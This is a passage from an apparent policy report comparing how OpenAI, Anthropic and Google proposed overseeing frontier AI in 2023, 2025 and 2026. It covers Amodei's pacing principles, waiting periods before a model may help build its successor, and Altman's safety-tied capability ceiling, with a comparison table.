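On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for an American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei meant the principles as a minimum and opposed broad preemption of state laws.

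The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Amodei wants the law to set it at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. Even if AI could design its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four.

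The shorter wait matters little when models take longer to build. If a company needs 60 days to build each model, 14 extra days reduce its output from six generations a year to about five, whereas 90 extra days reduce it to fewer than three. Anthropic's voluntary rule would therefore slow it down little until self-improvement became very fast, which is also when the company would be most tempted to drop the rule. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, a real sacrifice that makes the public statements more credible.

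At about the same time, Altman proposed a different kind of limit, according to webindia123's *I love people more* (2026). AI could become smarter than people only up to a ceiling, which companies could raise only as safety measures improved. The yearly limit on growth in OpenAI's 2023 plan would let AI reach any level eventually, while a ceiling tied to safety could stop progress for as long as safety work lagged.

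The ceiling is harder to measure, though. Compute can serve as a proxy for yearly growth, but nobody has a unit for how much smarter a machine is than a person. Tests that people write and mark also stop being informative once a model answers every question correctly.

### The three companies in 2023, 2025 and 2026

The table applies the four questions from the start of the report to each company's position. Google's 2023 entry is based on Hassabis's interviews, and its 2026 entry is based on what the company signed and what he said.

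| Company and year | Who would oversee? | Does it bind? | What triggers it? | What could the overseer do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | An international authority, after voluntary and national stages | Eventually | Capability, or resources such as compute | Inspect, require audits, restrict deployment |
| OpenAI, 2025 | One US federal office | No | The company's choice to take part | Test models and share intelligence |
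| OpenAI, 2026 | US testers and independent assessors; embedded evaluators; an international body | National tests would bind; evaluators are voluntary | The most capable systems | Test and report at home; slow development internationally |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Governments, using better tests | Not specified | Not specified | Test models and hold companies to account |
| Anthropic, 2025 | US government testers | Only if there is evidence of critical risk | Critical national security risk | Test models |
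| Anthropic, 2026 | Embedded evaluators and the US government; later an agreement with China | Evaluators are voluntary until a law requires them | Significant risk; use of a new model to build the next | Check and report; the government could halt development for a time |
| Google, 2023 | An expert panel, perhaps an inspector one day | Not specified | Not specified | Publish reports, perhaps audit |
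| Google, 2025 | The developer's home government | No | National security risks such as cyberattacks | Test models, without checkpoints on development |
| Google, 2026 | Outside assessors whom the company hires, and a committee of its board | No | Training and release of its models | Report problems to the board |

By the end of 2026, OpenAI had moved a long way back toward its position of May 2023, when its leaders proposed pacing, agreements between laboratories and an international body that could slow development. It had asked the White House for none of these in March 2025. Anthropic was asking for more than it ever had. Google signed the White House accord in September but did not join the Paris Call, and it did not endorse the employees' letter as a company, although some senior DeepMind staff signed it.

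In 2026, companies revived parts of the idea of an international inspector in separate proposals. Embedded evaluators would see more of a laboratory than the IAEA sees of a nuclear plant, but they come from private organisations and can't restrict anything. Amodei asked Congress to give the US government the power to halt development. The international body Altman and Pachocki proposed could slow the field, so companies brought back more than the softer parts of their 2023 proposals. But the companies' 2026 proposals don't give such a body the right to enter a laboratory or revive the licences Altman once asked senators for.

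Three and a half years after OpenAI's leaders set out voluntary, national and international stages of oversight, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for national laws, and Congress had not passed any.
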